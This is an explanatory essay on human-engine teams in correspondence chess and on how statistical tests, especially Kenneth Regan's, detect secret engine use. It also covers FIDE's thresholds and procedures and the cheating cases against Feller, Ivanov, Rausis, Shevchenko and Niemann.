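The human partner may still add something even when the games are drawn, because a wide range of positions lead to draws. Suppose one team keeps reaching positions that are half a pawn better for it, while another only reaches equal ones. If their opponents defend accurately enough to draw every game, both teams score half a point per game, and the results don't show that the first team played better.

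Every entrant in these finals also has a human partner, so an equal improvement to every team would not show up in the results, just as it would not show up in ratings. The results put a limit on how much the teams could differ from one another, but not on how much they differ from an engine alone.

We can estimate that limit from the 126 games, all of which were drawn. If we treat the games as independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a decisive game is about 3/126, or 2.4 percent. If the better team won every decisive game at that rate, it would average 0.512 points per game, equivalent to a lead of about 8 Elo points. An engine playing alone might be further behind than that, level, or even ahead.

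The draws do somewhat weaken the claim that people still help, though. If an engine playing alone would also draw every game against these opponents, its human partner adds no points, however good the partner's ideas are. If the engine alone would lose one game in 50 and the partner turns that loss into a draw, the partner adds an average of 0.01 points per game.

Organisers are looking for ways to tell stronger players from weaker ones again. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at about 98 percent in many correspondence tournaments. He describes a 78-game test, begun in November 2025, of a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw scores 3–1 in favour of a player with extra material, and a draw with equal material scores 2–2. The system could reveal some differences between players that ordinary draws hide, but it also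 changes what players aim for, and extra material is not always an advantage.

Another option is to start from unbalanced openings, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does. Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* mentions an ICCF event of this kind. According to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, its rules committee has also discussed a division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support. Such a division would probably produce more wins, but it would measure the skill of people rather than of human-engine teams. To measure what people contribute to those teams, it would be more useful to add engines playing alone.

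### How each human task lost its value

Choosing between engines mattered in 2005 because Fritz and Shredder had different weaknesses, and ZackS knew them. In Krakowski and colleagues' data, neither the rating nor the type of engine was related to a team's results. This suggests that by 2017 players had little left to gain from choosing well among the engines they used. It doesn't mean that a bad engine would have done just as well, since they were picking from a small group of excellent programs, some of them free.

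Directing the engine's search remained useful for longer. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world final, gives two examples from before neural-network engines in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In the first, engines recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an endgame with bishops on opposite colours, where the defender could block every route forward. Edwards found another move that kept the rooks on the board, and he won.

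In the second, a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards prepared a new 12th move. An engine rejects it in a shallow search because Black seems to win a piece three moves later. The engine finds White's reply, a bishop capture on h7, only once those moves are on the board. Edwards could find it by stepping through the line and letting the engine search again, a step Kramnik's team may have skipped in 2004. A stronger engine reaches the same position without help, so this kind of human contribution shrinks as engines search deeper.

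Edwards thinks people can still contribute through long-term planning. His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final is a good example of a human plan. Locked pawns left little for either side to do quickly, so Edwards planned to provoke Black into advancing one pawn, square by square, until he could attack on the other side of the board. The first advances took dozens of moves. Edwards believed he could force the next one too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

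Opening research used to win games because one player could know something the other didn't. ZackS won this way in 2005, and Edwards did for years. Edwards now describes databases that record what other users' engines have found, and a Chinese one that evaluates opening moves with a neural network. His opponents can use the same tools. Endgame knowledge is now just as widely available, because tablebases give the result with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces.

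Managing time helped ZackS in games with an hour per player. It matters much less in correspondence chess, where players have time to search every serious candidate move deeply. In faster games, a human partner can also be a disadvantage, because the engine waits while people discuss its suggestions.

### When the advantage ended

Edwards has argued both for human partners and that their time is nearly over. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he insisted that better computers had not decided the title. He described his new moves and long manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". His evidence is his own games, and he is well placed to know where the ideas came from. But a person can think of a move that the engine would have played anyway, or one that is no better than the engine's choice. Edwards won the title with only two more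 wins than losses, and he says that one win came from a clerical error.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards says that "everything has changed" with neural-network engines over roughly the previous two years. When he used these engines to check his old games, he found serious errors in almost all of them. This shows that better players once had more room to win, but not how much of the winning came from people rather than from better software.

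The championship results suggest an earlier and slower decline. Draws made up 88 percent of games in the final that began in 2011 and 93 percent in the one that ended in 2019, before Stockfish 12 was released. Leela Chess Zero, released in 2018, also came too late to explain most of the rise. Conventional engines had already removed most of the chances for a human to help, though the new engines may have removed the last of them.

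Freestyle chess doesn't show exactly when human partners stopped helping either. The evidence that the best teams could beat an unattended machine is fairly good for 2006 and 2007, despite differences in hardware. For later years, Krakowski and colleagues' data show that some people remained better partners than others, but not that anyone scored higher than their engine would have alone. The claim that today's teams are stronger than engines alone rests mainly on players' accounts of how they found their moves. No one has directly tested the opposite claim, that people add nothing at all. Any remaining human contribution in top correspondence chess is probably too small to win games from normal openings. Testing for it would require entering unattended copies of the same engines, with the same computing time, in events that start from unbalanced positions.

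## How statistics detect secret computer help

The ban on engine help during ordinary games is hard to enforce because a phone can run an engine that beats any grandmaster. But a player who secretly uses one still leaves a complete record of moves, and those moves may match an engine's more often than a person of that strength could manage alone.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known statistical test for secret computer help. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) name his method as the only approved one. A quick screening first covers every player in an event and shows officials where to look more closely. A much slower full test then examines selected players. Regan considers only the full test suitable for a statistical judgment.

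### Screening on a coin-flip scale

For the screening, an engine analyses each position a player faced, normally from move 9 to move 60. The software counts how often the player chose the engine's first move and measures the centipawn loss on the other moves. A formula turns these figures into the Raw Outlier Index. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan compares the index to the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. A score of 55 is unremarkable, but 65 is three standard deviations above average.

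A player rated 2100 matches Stockfish 16 on about 50 moves out of 100, so the coin is a good comparison. Match rates rise only from 39 percent at a rating of 1400 to 61 percent at 2800. The range is this narrow partly because some moves are obvious. If 20 positions in 100 have a best move that everyone finds, the 1400 player matches on 19 of the other 80 (24 percent) and the 2800 player on 41 (51 percent). Even the best players would then disagree with the engine on about half of the harder moves, so someone who copies every move stands out quickly.

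The index adjusts for rating, so both of these players would score about 50. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022), a talk to American and Canadian chess officials, labelled a score of 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. If scores follow an exact bell curve, an honest player reaches 65 about once in 740 performances (one player's games in one event) and 70 about once in 32,000. FIDE's prize-giving events now produce nearly 100,000 performances a year, so about three honest players a year should reach 70.

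Very high index scores seem to be more common than this curve implies. In 2023, Regan found a 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who had won only 4 points from 9 games. Chance should produce a 75 once in about 3.5 million performances, or once in 35 years at the current volume of performances. Regan presents the case as a natural outlier. If he is right, the index doesn't give precise odds. He says he keeps it on the coin-flip scale partly to discourage people from reading it that way.

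The fixed procedure also guards against two mistakes a suspicious opponent may make when checking a game at home. An engine changes its preferred move as it searches, so he may count a match if the player's move was ranked first at any moment. He may also count only the stretch of the game where the moves agreed. The screening stops the engine at a set point and counts the whole range of moves. It also covers the opponents' play, so officials can see whether a surprising winner played unusually well or just faced people who played badly.

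### Why forced moves make honest play look suspicious

Suppose a player rated 2100 faces 100 positions. Usually 20 of them have an obvious best move, which she always finds, and she matches the engine on 30 of the other 80, for a total of 50 matches. In her next tournament, 40 of her 100 positions are obvious because there are more forced recaptures and answers to checks. If she plays as well as before, she should match on 40 + (0.375 × 60), or 62.5. With a little luck she matches on 66.

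The screening compares her 66 matches with the usual 50. On match rate alone it gives her an index of 66, which an honest player should reach only once in about 1,450 performances. Her matches should instead be compared with the predicted 62.5. The obvious moves add no randomness, so the standard deviation comes only from the other 60 moves and is √(60 × 0.375 × 0.625), or 3.75. She is 3.5 matches, or 0.93 standard deviations, above the prediction, and more than one honest player in six would do at least that well.

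The full test makes this second comparison. Regan says it most often shows that a player's positions were more forcing than usual, and that players who scored above 65 in the screening often turn out to be completely normal.

### How the full test predicts each move

The full test assigns a probability to every legal move in every position, using only the engine's value for each move and a few numbers that describe the player. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player tells apart moves of slightly different value, and lower is better. Consistency, c, measures how well the player avoids large errors, and higher is better. Regan later added a third number related to depth of thinking. He fitted these numbers to slow in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating, so that each rating has its own typical values (Regan, 2024, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*).

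The two-number version appears in Regan (2017), in *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*. Rearranged, its main equation is

probability of a move = (probability of the best move)^E, where E = e^((d/s)^c)

and d is how much worse the move is than the best one. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines the probability of the best move. The table applies this to two invented positions with four legal moves each, using s = 0.08 and c = 0.5. These are close to the values that Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article by an economics consultancy, gives for a player rated 2700.

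| Move | Loss in a quiet position (pawns) | Probability | Loss in a forcing position (pawns) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 51% | 0 | 93% |
| Second | 0.02 | 33% | 1.28 | 2% |
| Third | 0.08 | 16% | 1.28 | 2% |
| Fourth | 0.32 | under 1% | 1.28 | 2% |

Repeatedly finding the engine's move in quiet positions would be evidence of computer help, but a match in a forcing position is almost no evidence.

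The test then compares the player's matches with the total that these probabilities predict. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the comparison as a z-score, which counts how many standard deviations a result lies from the prediction:

z = (observed matches − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

Here p is the predicted probability of the engine's first choice in each position.

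Regan calculates three z-scores and combines them into one overall score. The first uses exact matches. The second also credits moves that the engine rates as equal to its first choice, which fixes one of the weaknesses of match rate. The third uses a scaled version of average centipawn loss. The standard way to combine independent z-scores is to add them and divide by the square root of how many there are, so three scores of 3 would give 9/√3, or 5.2. But these three measures overlap heavily, since a player who finds the best move also loses no centipawns, so this formula would exaggerate the evidence.

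Moves in the same game are not fully independent, because several may belong to one plan. Regan lowers his z-scores by 10 to 15 percent to allow for this, so a raw score of 5.5 drops to between 4.7 and 4.95.

Regan checks the model by drawing random sets of real games at each rating level, treating each set as one imaginary player, and testing whether the z-scores follow a bell curve. This is good evidence that moderately high scores are about as rare as the model predicts, but weaker evidence about a score of 5. In 2017, he had only several hundred to a few thousand suitable games per rating level, so his imaginary players shared many of the same games. The claim that an honest player scores 5 only once in 3.5 million performances therefore rests mainly on the shape of the bell curve.

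Legal preparation is another problem, since a player may have memorised engine moves at home. The 2017 procedure leaves out the first eight moves and any later moves that players rated 2300 or higher had already played, but it still counts new moves that a player prepared privately. Suppose a game leaves 25 moves to grade, and the player memorised ten of them with an engine. If he would normally match the engine on half of them, preparation adds about five matches, which is two standard deviations in a single game. Regan lists home preparation among the reasonable defences a player can offer.

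### Intrinsic performance ratings

The same model can estimate, as an Elo rating, how well someone played. Regan fits s and c to the player's own moves, instead of taking them from the player's rating, and looks up which rating usually goes with those values. He calls the result an intrinsic performance rating (IPR), and it depends on the quality of the moves, not on who won.

Oxera describes the cheating test as a comparison between a player's IPR and official rating. According to Regan, the test instead uses the parameters for the official rating to predict the player's moves, then measures how far the actual moves differ from the prediction. It doesn't fit parameters to the accused player's games, because a few games are too little data to do that reliably. The margin of error around an IPR also describes only how precise the estimate is, not the chance that an honest player would have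 performed so well.

An IPR is useful as a supporting check. An IPR above 3000 means the moves were better than people normally play. If a player rated 1800 has an IPR of 2500, the performance is extraordinary, but a person could have produced it. Regan also uses IPRs to study whether ratings have drifted and how fast children improve.

The experts in the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), including Regan, call two simpler figures, accuracy percentages and performance ratings, unreliable for proving misconduct. They also urge great care in interpreting winning streaks.

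### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE applies its current rules to cases from 18 November 2024 onward. If a player's z-score is above the threshold, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player must rebut this. The threshold is 4.25 for online chess and 5.00 for over-the-board chess when there is no other evidence. A score of 2.50 is enough to support a case that also has other evidence, such as a hidden phone.

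These numbers appear to be current. FIDE (2025) changed its fair-play definitions and some financial and title regulations in December 2025, and the decisions FIDE (2026) lists up to 24 November 2026 include no change to the thresholds. Some older descriptions, including Oxera's, still give a single threshold of 4.5.

An honest player exceeds 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances and 5.00 about once in 3.5 million. Far more evidence is needed over the board because cheating is much rarer there, so a larger share of the players with any given score are honest.

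### The odds that a flagged player cheated

A z-score of 4 occurs by chance about once in 32,000 performances, but this does not mean that the odds of cheating are 32,000 to 1. Those odds also depend on the base rate, the share of players who cheat:

odds of cheating = (cheats / honest players) × (chance that a cheat reaches the score / chance that an honest player does)

Regan estimates the rate of cheating at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online, and between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 in person. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 3.5 million in-person performances would include about 350 by cheats, and about one honest player would reach a z-score of 5.00 by luck. If all the cheats reached it too, the odds that a flagged player cheated would be about 350 to 1.

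| z-score | How often an honest player reaches it | Odds of cheating online (1 cheat in 50) | Odds of cheating in person (1 cheat in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 62 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 32,000 | 640 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1,900 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 71,000 to 1 | 350 to 1 |

A score of 4.25 makes cheating nearly certain online, but an accusation based on the same score over the board would be wrong about one time in ten. FIDE aims for 99 to 99.9 percent confidence, and both thresholds roughly meet that on these figures. FIDE puts the odds that such a score online reflects cheating at about 1,000 to 1, which corresponds to a base rate of about 1 in 95.

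The base rates are uncertain. TarjeiJS reports in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that Chess.com closes 0.3 percent of its monthly active accounts for breaking fair-play rules. If 3 in 1,000 players cheat, the odds that a player with a z-score of 4.25 cheated are about 280 to 1, which is still within FIDE's range. But the closure rate leaves out undetected cheats and includes any accounts the site closed by mistake.

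The odds also depend on whether the base rate counts players or performances. A z-score describes a particular set of games, and someone who cheats once a year plays most games honestly. If 1 player in 50 cheats during a year, and each cheater does so in one event out of ten, then 1 performance in 500 involves cheating. The odds in the online column would then be about a tenth as high.

The rate of cheating in in-person chess is mostly a matter of judgment, because so few cases come to light. If 1 player in 1,000 cheated, a score of 4.25 would give odds of 94 to 1 that a player had cheated. FIDE's choice of 5.00 therefore depends on an estimate that is hard to check.

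### Cheats who would not cross the threshold

The table is accurate only if every cheat reaches the score in question, and most cheats probably don't. If only one cheat in ten would reach 5.00 in person, the odds are 35 to 1 instead of 350 to 1. If only one in a hundred would, they fall to 3.5 to 1, even though the flagged player's z-score is the same.

Regan argues that a test's failure to catch most cheats doesn't change the odds that a flagged player cheated. In his example, an online test at z = 4 covers 30,000 people, including 600 cheats and one honest player having a brilliant day. A test that detects only a tenth of the cheats finds 60. Regan reasons that it would also have only a one-in-ten chance of flagging the brilliant player, so the odds stay at 600 to 1.

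That reasoning works only if the test misses brilliant honest play as often as it misses cheating. But the meaning of a z-score of 4 depends on how often honest players reach it, and Regan has calibrated his model so that they do so about once in 32,000 performances. That rate stays the same when cheats take help on fewer moves. With a properly calibrated test, the odds in his example are about 60 to 1.

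A better defence of his figures is that the base rate may count only cheats whom officials caught. It would then already exclude those who would have stayed below the threshold, and multiplying by the detection rate would exclude them twice. FIDE does refer to the "observed" rate of cheating. But this defence also requires that the people counted in that rate were caught with evidence of about the same strength, and no one has published that comparison.

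### Testing very many players

When officials test enough players, some honest ones are likely to get unusual scores by chance. In a 500-player tournament, about 11 honest players should have z-scores above 2. If 1,000 honest players compete in a week, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one has a z-score above 3.10, even though each has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance. That player will probably have had excellent results, which other people will notice.

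Regan's *Littlewood's Law* (2013) is named after the mathematician John Littlewood, who argued that anyone who sees enough events will regularly see a "miracle". Regan estimated that tournaments in a leading weekly roundup produced about 1,000 performances a week. At that rate, chance alone would produce a score of 4.00 about every seven months and a 5.00 about every 60 years, which was his main argument for a threshold of 5.00. With today's 100,000 performances a year, chance would produce a 4.00 about every four months and a 5.00 about every 35 years.

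The same effect applies to one player over a career. Someone who plays 150 tournaments honestly has a 78 percent chance of at least one result that should happen only once in a hundred tournaments. An accuser who searches the player's whole record will therefore usually find such a result.

Online volumes are much larger. Chess.com closes more than 100,000 accounts a month, or 0.3 percent of its active users, which implies about 33 million active users. If the site tested each of them once a month at FIDE's online threshold, about 350 honest people a month would cross it. They would be a tiny share of all the people flagged, but the error would still matter to each of them.

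Other evidence helps because it singles out a player for a reason unrelated to how well he played. Suppose officials find a phone on a player and would put the chance of cheating at 30 percent before looking at any moves. A z-score of 2.50 then raises the odds of cheating to 161 × 0.3/0.7, or about 69 to 1, if cheats would normally score that high. The other evidence has to be relevant. In Regan's counterexample, officials notice that a high-scoring player is wearing green sneakers. Very few players wear them, but they have nothing to do with cheating, and everyone has some unusual feature that an accuser could pick out after seeing the score.

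### How evidence builds up over many moves

A cheat who takes help on only some moves is harder to detect, but the evidence grows with each game. If a player who normally matches the engine on 50 percent of moves secretly follows the engine on a fifth of them, the overall match rate rises to (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 50), or 60 percent.

Over n moves, this produces 0.1 × n extra matches. The standard deviation is 0.5 × √n, so

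z = 0.1n / (0.5√n) = 0.2√n

The average z-score is 2 after 100 moves and 5 after 625. Judging by Regan's figures, a game has about 25 to 28 graded moves, so 625 moves is roughly two and a half nine-game tournaments. Someone who copied every move would reach 5 after 25 moves. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the number of moves, halving the share of assisted moves quadruples the number of moves needed to reach the same score.

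Two refinements to this calculation roughly cancel out. The full test removes the noise from obvious moves, which would lower the 625 to about 470 if a fifth of positions are obvious. Regan's 10 to 15 percent reduction for related moves would then raise it to between 580 and 650.

Even when the average z-score for such cheats reaches 5, about half of them would score below it. Catching nine out of ten would take about 980 moves in the simple calculation. After one nine-game tournament of 250 moves, their average z-score is 3.2, and only about 3 percent would cross 5.00. This low detection rate would cut the in-person odds in the table from 350 to 1 to about 10 to 1. About three quarters would cross 2.50, so the test is much more useful when officials also have physical evidence.

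Collecting more games also magnifies the effect of any error in the player's rating. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the match rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points per 100 Elo. An honest junior who is 200 points stronger than her rating should match about 3 percentage points more often than the model predicts. This adds 1 to her z-score over 250 moves and 3 over 2,500, and would take her past 5.00 after about 6,300. In practice, her rating would probably catch up first. But the pandemic froze ratings, so Regan estimated young players' true strength separately.

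### Help on only a few moves

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) found that one or two assisted moves per game can raise the average score in games between engines from 0.51 to 0.71 or 0.82. Help on so few moves barely changes a player's match rate, an objection critics were already raising to Regan's method in 2013.

Turk and Polson identify two related weaknesses in the z-score. It adds up all the player's matches with the engine's moves, which discards information about which positions the player got right. It also assumes a single test, while officials may want to check a player again after every round, and each check is another chance for a false alarm.

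One proposed detector uses the order in which good moves and difficult positions occur, and multiplies the evidence from successive games. It flags a player when the product reaches 100. An honest player has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching that level, however often officials check. In simulations, the detector flagged none of 400 honest players and 98 percent of blatant cheats, half of them within 14 games. It almost never detected the subtlest cheats within 60 games. The simulated cheats followed the pattern the detector looks for, so it might do worse against real ones. The 1 percent limit applies to each player separately, so monitoring 1,000 honest players could produce up to ten false alarms on average.

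Machine learning has not solved the problem of judging single games either. Oxera describes a 2021 experiment in which neural networks classified Lichess games as honest or assisted. They classified 52 to 57 percent of new games correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The training labels were probably part of the problem, because the researchers had to assume that players banned for cheating had cheated in the games and on the moves used in the experiment.

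A widely cited result suggesting that Regan's method accuses too many honest players is not a reliable estimate of how often the full test makes mistakes. According to Oxera, Barnes and Hernandez-Castro analysed 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was nearly impossible, and found that the system would mark at least 92 players as suspicious. A correctly applied z-score threshold of 4.5 should flag fewer than one, even if it tests both players in every game separately. Regan says their paper seems to mistake a player's rank among all players for a z-score. The result is still a good warning against using raw engine agreement as proof of cheating.

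### What Chess.com and Lichess disclose

Besides the moves themselves, online platforms can record how long each move took, where a user clicked and when the user switched to another window. Regan gives an example in which the moves and this behaviour each produce a z-score of 3.5. If the two scores are independent, they combine to 7/√2, or 4.95, which is well above FIDE's online threshold even though neither score reaches it alone. But the scores may not be independent, because a player having a very good day may also play unusually fast, and the two scores would then partly measure the same thing.

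Chess.com publishes only an outline of its method. Its page *Fair Play And Cheat-Detection* describes a statistical model of how likely a person is to match an engine's top choices and to outplay some of the greatest players in history. The company has shown the full set of data and measurements to outside grandmasters, who signed non-disclosure agreements and then wrote testimonials. According to another company page, *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, staff run simulations on millions of moves to learn the limits of human play. They aim to catch as many cheats as possible while keeping false positives low.

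According to *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, Chess.com closed the accounts of 1.1 percent of participants in its weekly event for titled players between March 2023 and March 2024. Of the 674 players who did better than expected at least once, 3.6 percent, or about 24, eventually had their accounts closed for cheating in the event. An unusually good result is therefore weak evidence of cheating by itself, at least by Chess.com's own standard.

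Lichess is open-source, so outsiders have been able to study the code of its detection tools. Oxera's statement that both platforms' methods are unpublished is therefore too strong. To measure how often the tools are wrong, outsiders would also need the training data, the settings in use and the moderators' later decisions.

Chess.com has a good reason to keep its code secret. As The Conversation's *Chess how to spot a potential cheat* explains, would-be cheats who could read it would know how to avoid detection. Regan, by contrast, says he accepted a less sensitive test so that he could explain it, and anyone can read his equations and FIDE's thresholds. But his system isn't fully open in practice. When he described it for arbiters, they still had no server on which to run the screening themselves, and he has resisted making full-test results available on demand because he fears a rush to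 judgment.

Chess.com's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its false-positive rate. An accused player cannot tell whether the model allowed for forced moves, home preparation or an outdated rating, all of which can make honest play look suspicious. The investigation team also rules on appeals, so appeals aren't an independent check. The whole fair-play staff is about 30 people, and Chess.com closes more than 100,000 accounts a month. Each person would have to handle over 3,000 cases a month, which leaves little time to review most of them carefully.

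Chess.com could publish error rates without revealing its methods. An independent statistician could run its detection system on a mix of games from closely supervised tournaments and games in which volunteers used an engine under controlled conditions. The share of honest players the system flagged would give the false-positive rate, and the share of assisted players it missed would replace the assumption that it flags every cheat.

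## How evidence is judged and accusations are handled

Before a player with a z-score above the threshold can be banned, someone has to open a case, collect the other evidence and decide whether the player has an innocent explanation. Chess.com's own staff do all of this. FIDE splits the work between its Fair Play Commission, which investigates, and its Ethics & Disciplinary Commission, which judges. The same two bodies also deal with players who accuse others without good grounds.

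### From complaint to appeal

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can complain, but only in writing on an official form. During a tournament the form goes to the chief fair play officer or, if there is none, to the chief arbiter, who is the head referee. The official must warn the complainant that a manifestly unfounded complaint carries a penalty, investigate, and report to the Fair Play Commission. Someone who complains after the tournament must explain the delay. The time limit is five years for over-the-board events and one year for online ones.

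FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone played too well for his rating. A z-score also measures how much better someone played than his rating predicts, but it comes from a fixed procedure with an estimated rate of false alarms. The complainant may be judging from a single game, probably one he just lost.

A panel of up to three commission members examines the physical evidence, what witnesses saw and the statistics, and it can ask grandmasters for their opinion. If the panel agrees unanimously that there was no cheating, or too little evidence of it, the case ends. Otherwise it hears the accused player's side, writes a report and proposes a sanction, and the full commission votes on whether to send the case to the judges. Everyone involved must keep the investigation confidential until it is finished. This protects innocent players,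 but their opponents can't tell whether anyone has taken a suspicion seriously.

National federations usually handle cases from smaller events, unless a titled player is involved. A national sanction applies only in that country unless the Fair Play Commission adopts it, so a player banned at home may still be able to compete abroad.

Three judges give the first ruling. The losing side has 21 days to appeal to a separate chamber within FIDE, and a player who appeals pays a €500 fee. After that, a player can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne.

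### Two rules about proof

Normally the side that brings a case has to prove it. The standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction", which the Court of Arbitration for Sport uses and which lies between the usual civil and criminal standards. But once the Fair Play Commission starts proceedings, a player whose z-score is above FIDE's threshold is presumed to have cheated and must rebut that presumption.

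A player can document some innocent explanations, for example by producing the file in which she prepared her opening moves or by showing that her rating was out of date. The rule is hardest on a player who had the best tournament of her life through pure luck, because she has no such evidence to offer.

How often this happens depends on how many of the players above the threshold are honest. The presumption will rarely harm anyone innocent if there are 350 cheats to one honest player, as estimated earlier. If the ratio is 10 to 1, the less favourable estimate, about one defendant in 11 is innocent and may have no way of proving it. The commission can reduce this risk by looking for other evidence before it starts proceedings. None of the over-the-board cases described below depended on the presumption.

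The other rule makes it an offence for a player, official or federation to allege cheating, in public or in private, without acceptable grounds for a reasonable suspicion. An accuser does not have to be right, but a reasonable person who saw the evidence must be able to believe that cheating could have occurred. Players may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during an event so that officials can watch the suspect. The commission can issue a warning for an unfounded formal complaint and can send severe or repeated cases to the judges. It normally counts an accusation as severe if the accuser spreads it among other players or on social media.

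### Feller, Ivanov and Rausis

The French grandmaster Sébastien Feller won an individual gold medal at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a competition between national teams. A French federation official then came across a text message on the phone of Cyril Marzolo, a French player who was following the games from home with an engine. Marzolo confessed to sending moves to the team captain, Arnaud Hauchard, who passed them to Feller in the playing hall. The confession was persuasive because it incriminated Marzolo too, and records of the text messages supported it.

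Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated 2227, beat several grandmasters at a tournament in Zadar, Croatia, in December 2012. Regan found that Ivanov's moves matched an engine's far more often than they should have. A search found nothing. In 2013 Ivanov refused to take off his shoes for an inspection at another event, and he later lost his right to play after another dispute over a search. Nobody found a device and he never confessed, so the evidence in this case is less direct than in the others.

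Ivanov's often-cited loss in Zadar, in the round when the organisers switched off the live broadcast, is weaker evidence of cheating than it sounds. Suppose a player really performing at 2700 would lose such a game one time in five, and a 2200 player cut off from help would lose it four times in five. The loss would then multiply the odds of cheating by only four.

Igors Rausis, a grandmaster, raised his rating to nearly 2700 in his late fifties, an age at which most players decline. The rise had a possible innocent explanation, since he had achieved it mainly by beating much weaker opponents. Fair-play officials were already watching him when a photograph taken at a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019 showed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle. He admitted that the phone was his. The photograph settled the case, but taking it was a serious invasion of privacy that would have been hard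 to defend if he had been innocent.

| Player | Evidence that settled the case | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Feller (2010) | Accomplice's confession and text-message records | Two years and nine months |
| Ivanov (2012–13) | Refused inspections, together with statistics | Permanent ban by the Bulgarian federation |
| Rausis (2019) | Photograph with a phone, and his admission | Six years and loss of the grandmaster title |
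| Shevchenko (2024) | Phones found at the venue, and his confession | Three years, one of them suspended, and loss of the title |

### Two phones at the Spanish Team Championship

The last case in the table illustrates the whole procedure. Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster ranked among the world's top 100, was playing in the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024. ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025) reports that his repeated visits to the same toilet cubicle aroused suspicion. According to FIDE's *Case No: 06/2024* (2025), officials found a phone in a restroom on 13 October and learned that a cleaner had found another there the day before. The organisers expelled him. FIDE provisionally suspended him on 18 October, and he admitted cheating three days later.

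Regan's test was inconclusive. In Shevchenko's game against the Spanish grandmaster Francisco Vallejo Pons, three of eight statistical results reached 2.50, enough for a z-score to support other evidence. The Fair Play Commission conceded that it could not pick out one game and ignore the other results, but argued that the statistics did not clear Shevchenko. The commission was right, because a short event provides few moves to test and a confession is much stronger evidence than a low z-score.

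Shevchenko's appeal was about the punishment. His lawyer asked for a ban of at most 12 months and argued that Shevchenko had only attempted to cheat. FIDE's regulations count an attempt as cheating. The commission explained that players caught with a device tend to deny using it, and that such denials are hard to disprove. Shevchenko had also written that he used the phone to open the Lichess app.

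FIDE's code allows bans from one month to 15 years, or for life in exceptional cases. The first ruling banned Shevchenko for three years, with one suspended, and let him keep his title. Both sides appealed. Shevchenko's side cited a player banned for one year for using chess software on his phone during a game, and two others banned for two years each although they neither admitted guilt nor showed remorse. The commission argued that a top player is a role model and that taking the title would deter others.

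According to FIDE, the appeal judges unanimously rejected Shevchenko's appeal in August 2025 and accepted the commission's. They left his ban unchanged but took away his grandmaster title. He was the fourth player to lose that title, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*. The active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026.

Comparing the sentences suggests that confessing did not help Shevchenko much. If admitting guilt does little or nothing to shorten a ban, players have less reason to cooperate, which matters because confessions have been among the best evidence in these cases.

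### Niemann and Carlsen

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen lost with White to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Later that month he resigned an online game against Niemann after one move, then said in a statement that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. People discussing the case publicly soon treated several separate questions as one.

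What Niemann admitted was cheating online, at the ages of 12 and 16. He denied ever cheating over the board.

In October 2022, Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them in events with prize money. The latest of these games were in 2020, when he was 17. The report contradicted his account of how much he had cheated, but it presented no direct evidence that he had cheated in person, against Carlsen or anyone else.

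Regan examined Niemann's over-the-board games from the previous two years and found nothing abnormal. This is evidence against regular help over many games. Someone who secretly followed an engine on a fifth of his moves would reach a z-score of 2.50 in about three-quarters of nine-game tournaments, so he would be unlikely to stay below that score in several tournaments. The finding is much weaker evidence against help in a single game, or on one or two moves.

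The online cheating is limited evidence of cheating in person. Regan's lower estimate is that one in-person player in 10,000 cheats. Even if someone who had cheated online were 50 times as likely as others to cheat in person, the chance would be only 1 in 200 before anyone looked at the game.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, rejecting the antitrust claims and declining to decide the remaining ones, including defamation, which Niemann could have taken to a state court. The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again and stood by its report, including the finding that there was no determinative evidence of in-person cheating. Carlsen acknowledged that finding and agreed to play him in future. No court ruled on whether Niemann had cheated or Carlsen had defamed him.

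FIDE's judges fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason but acquitted him of making a reckless accusation. They recognised that someone can have reasonable grounds for suspicion even if a full inquiry later finds no cheating, a precedent that became important in the next major case.

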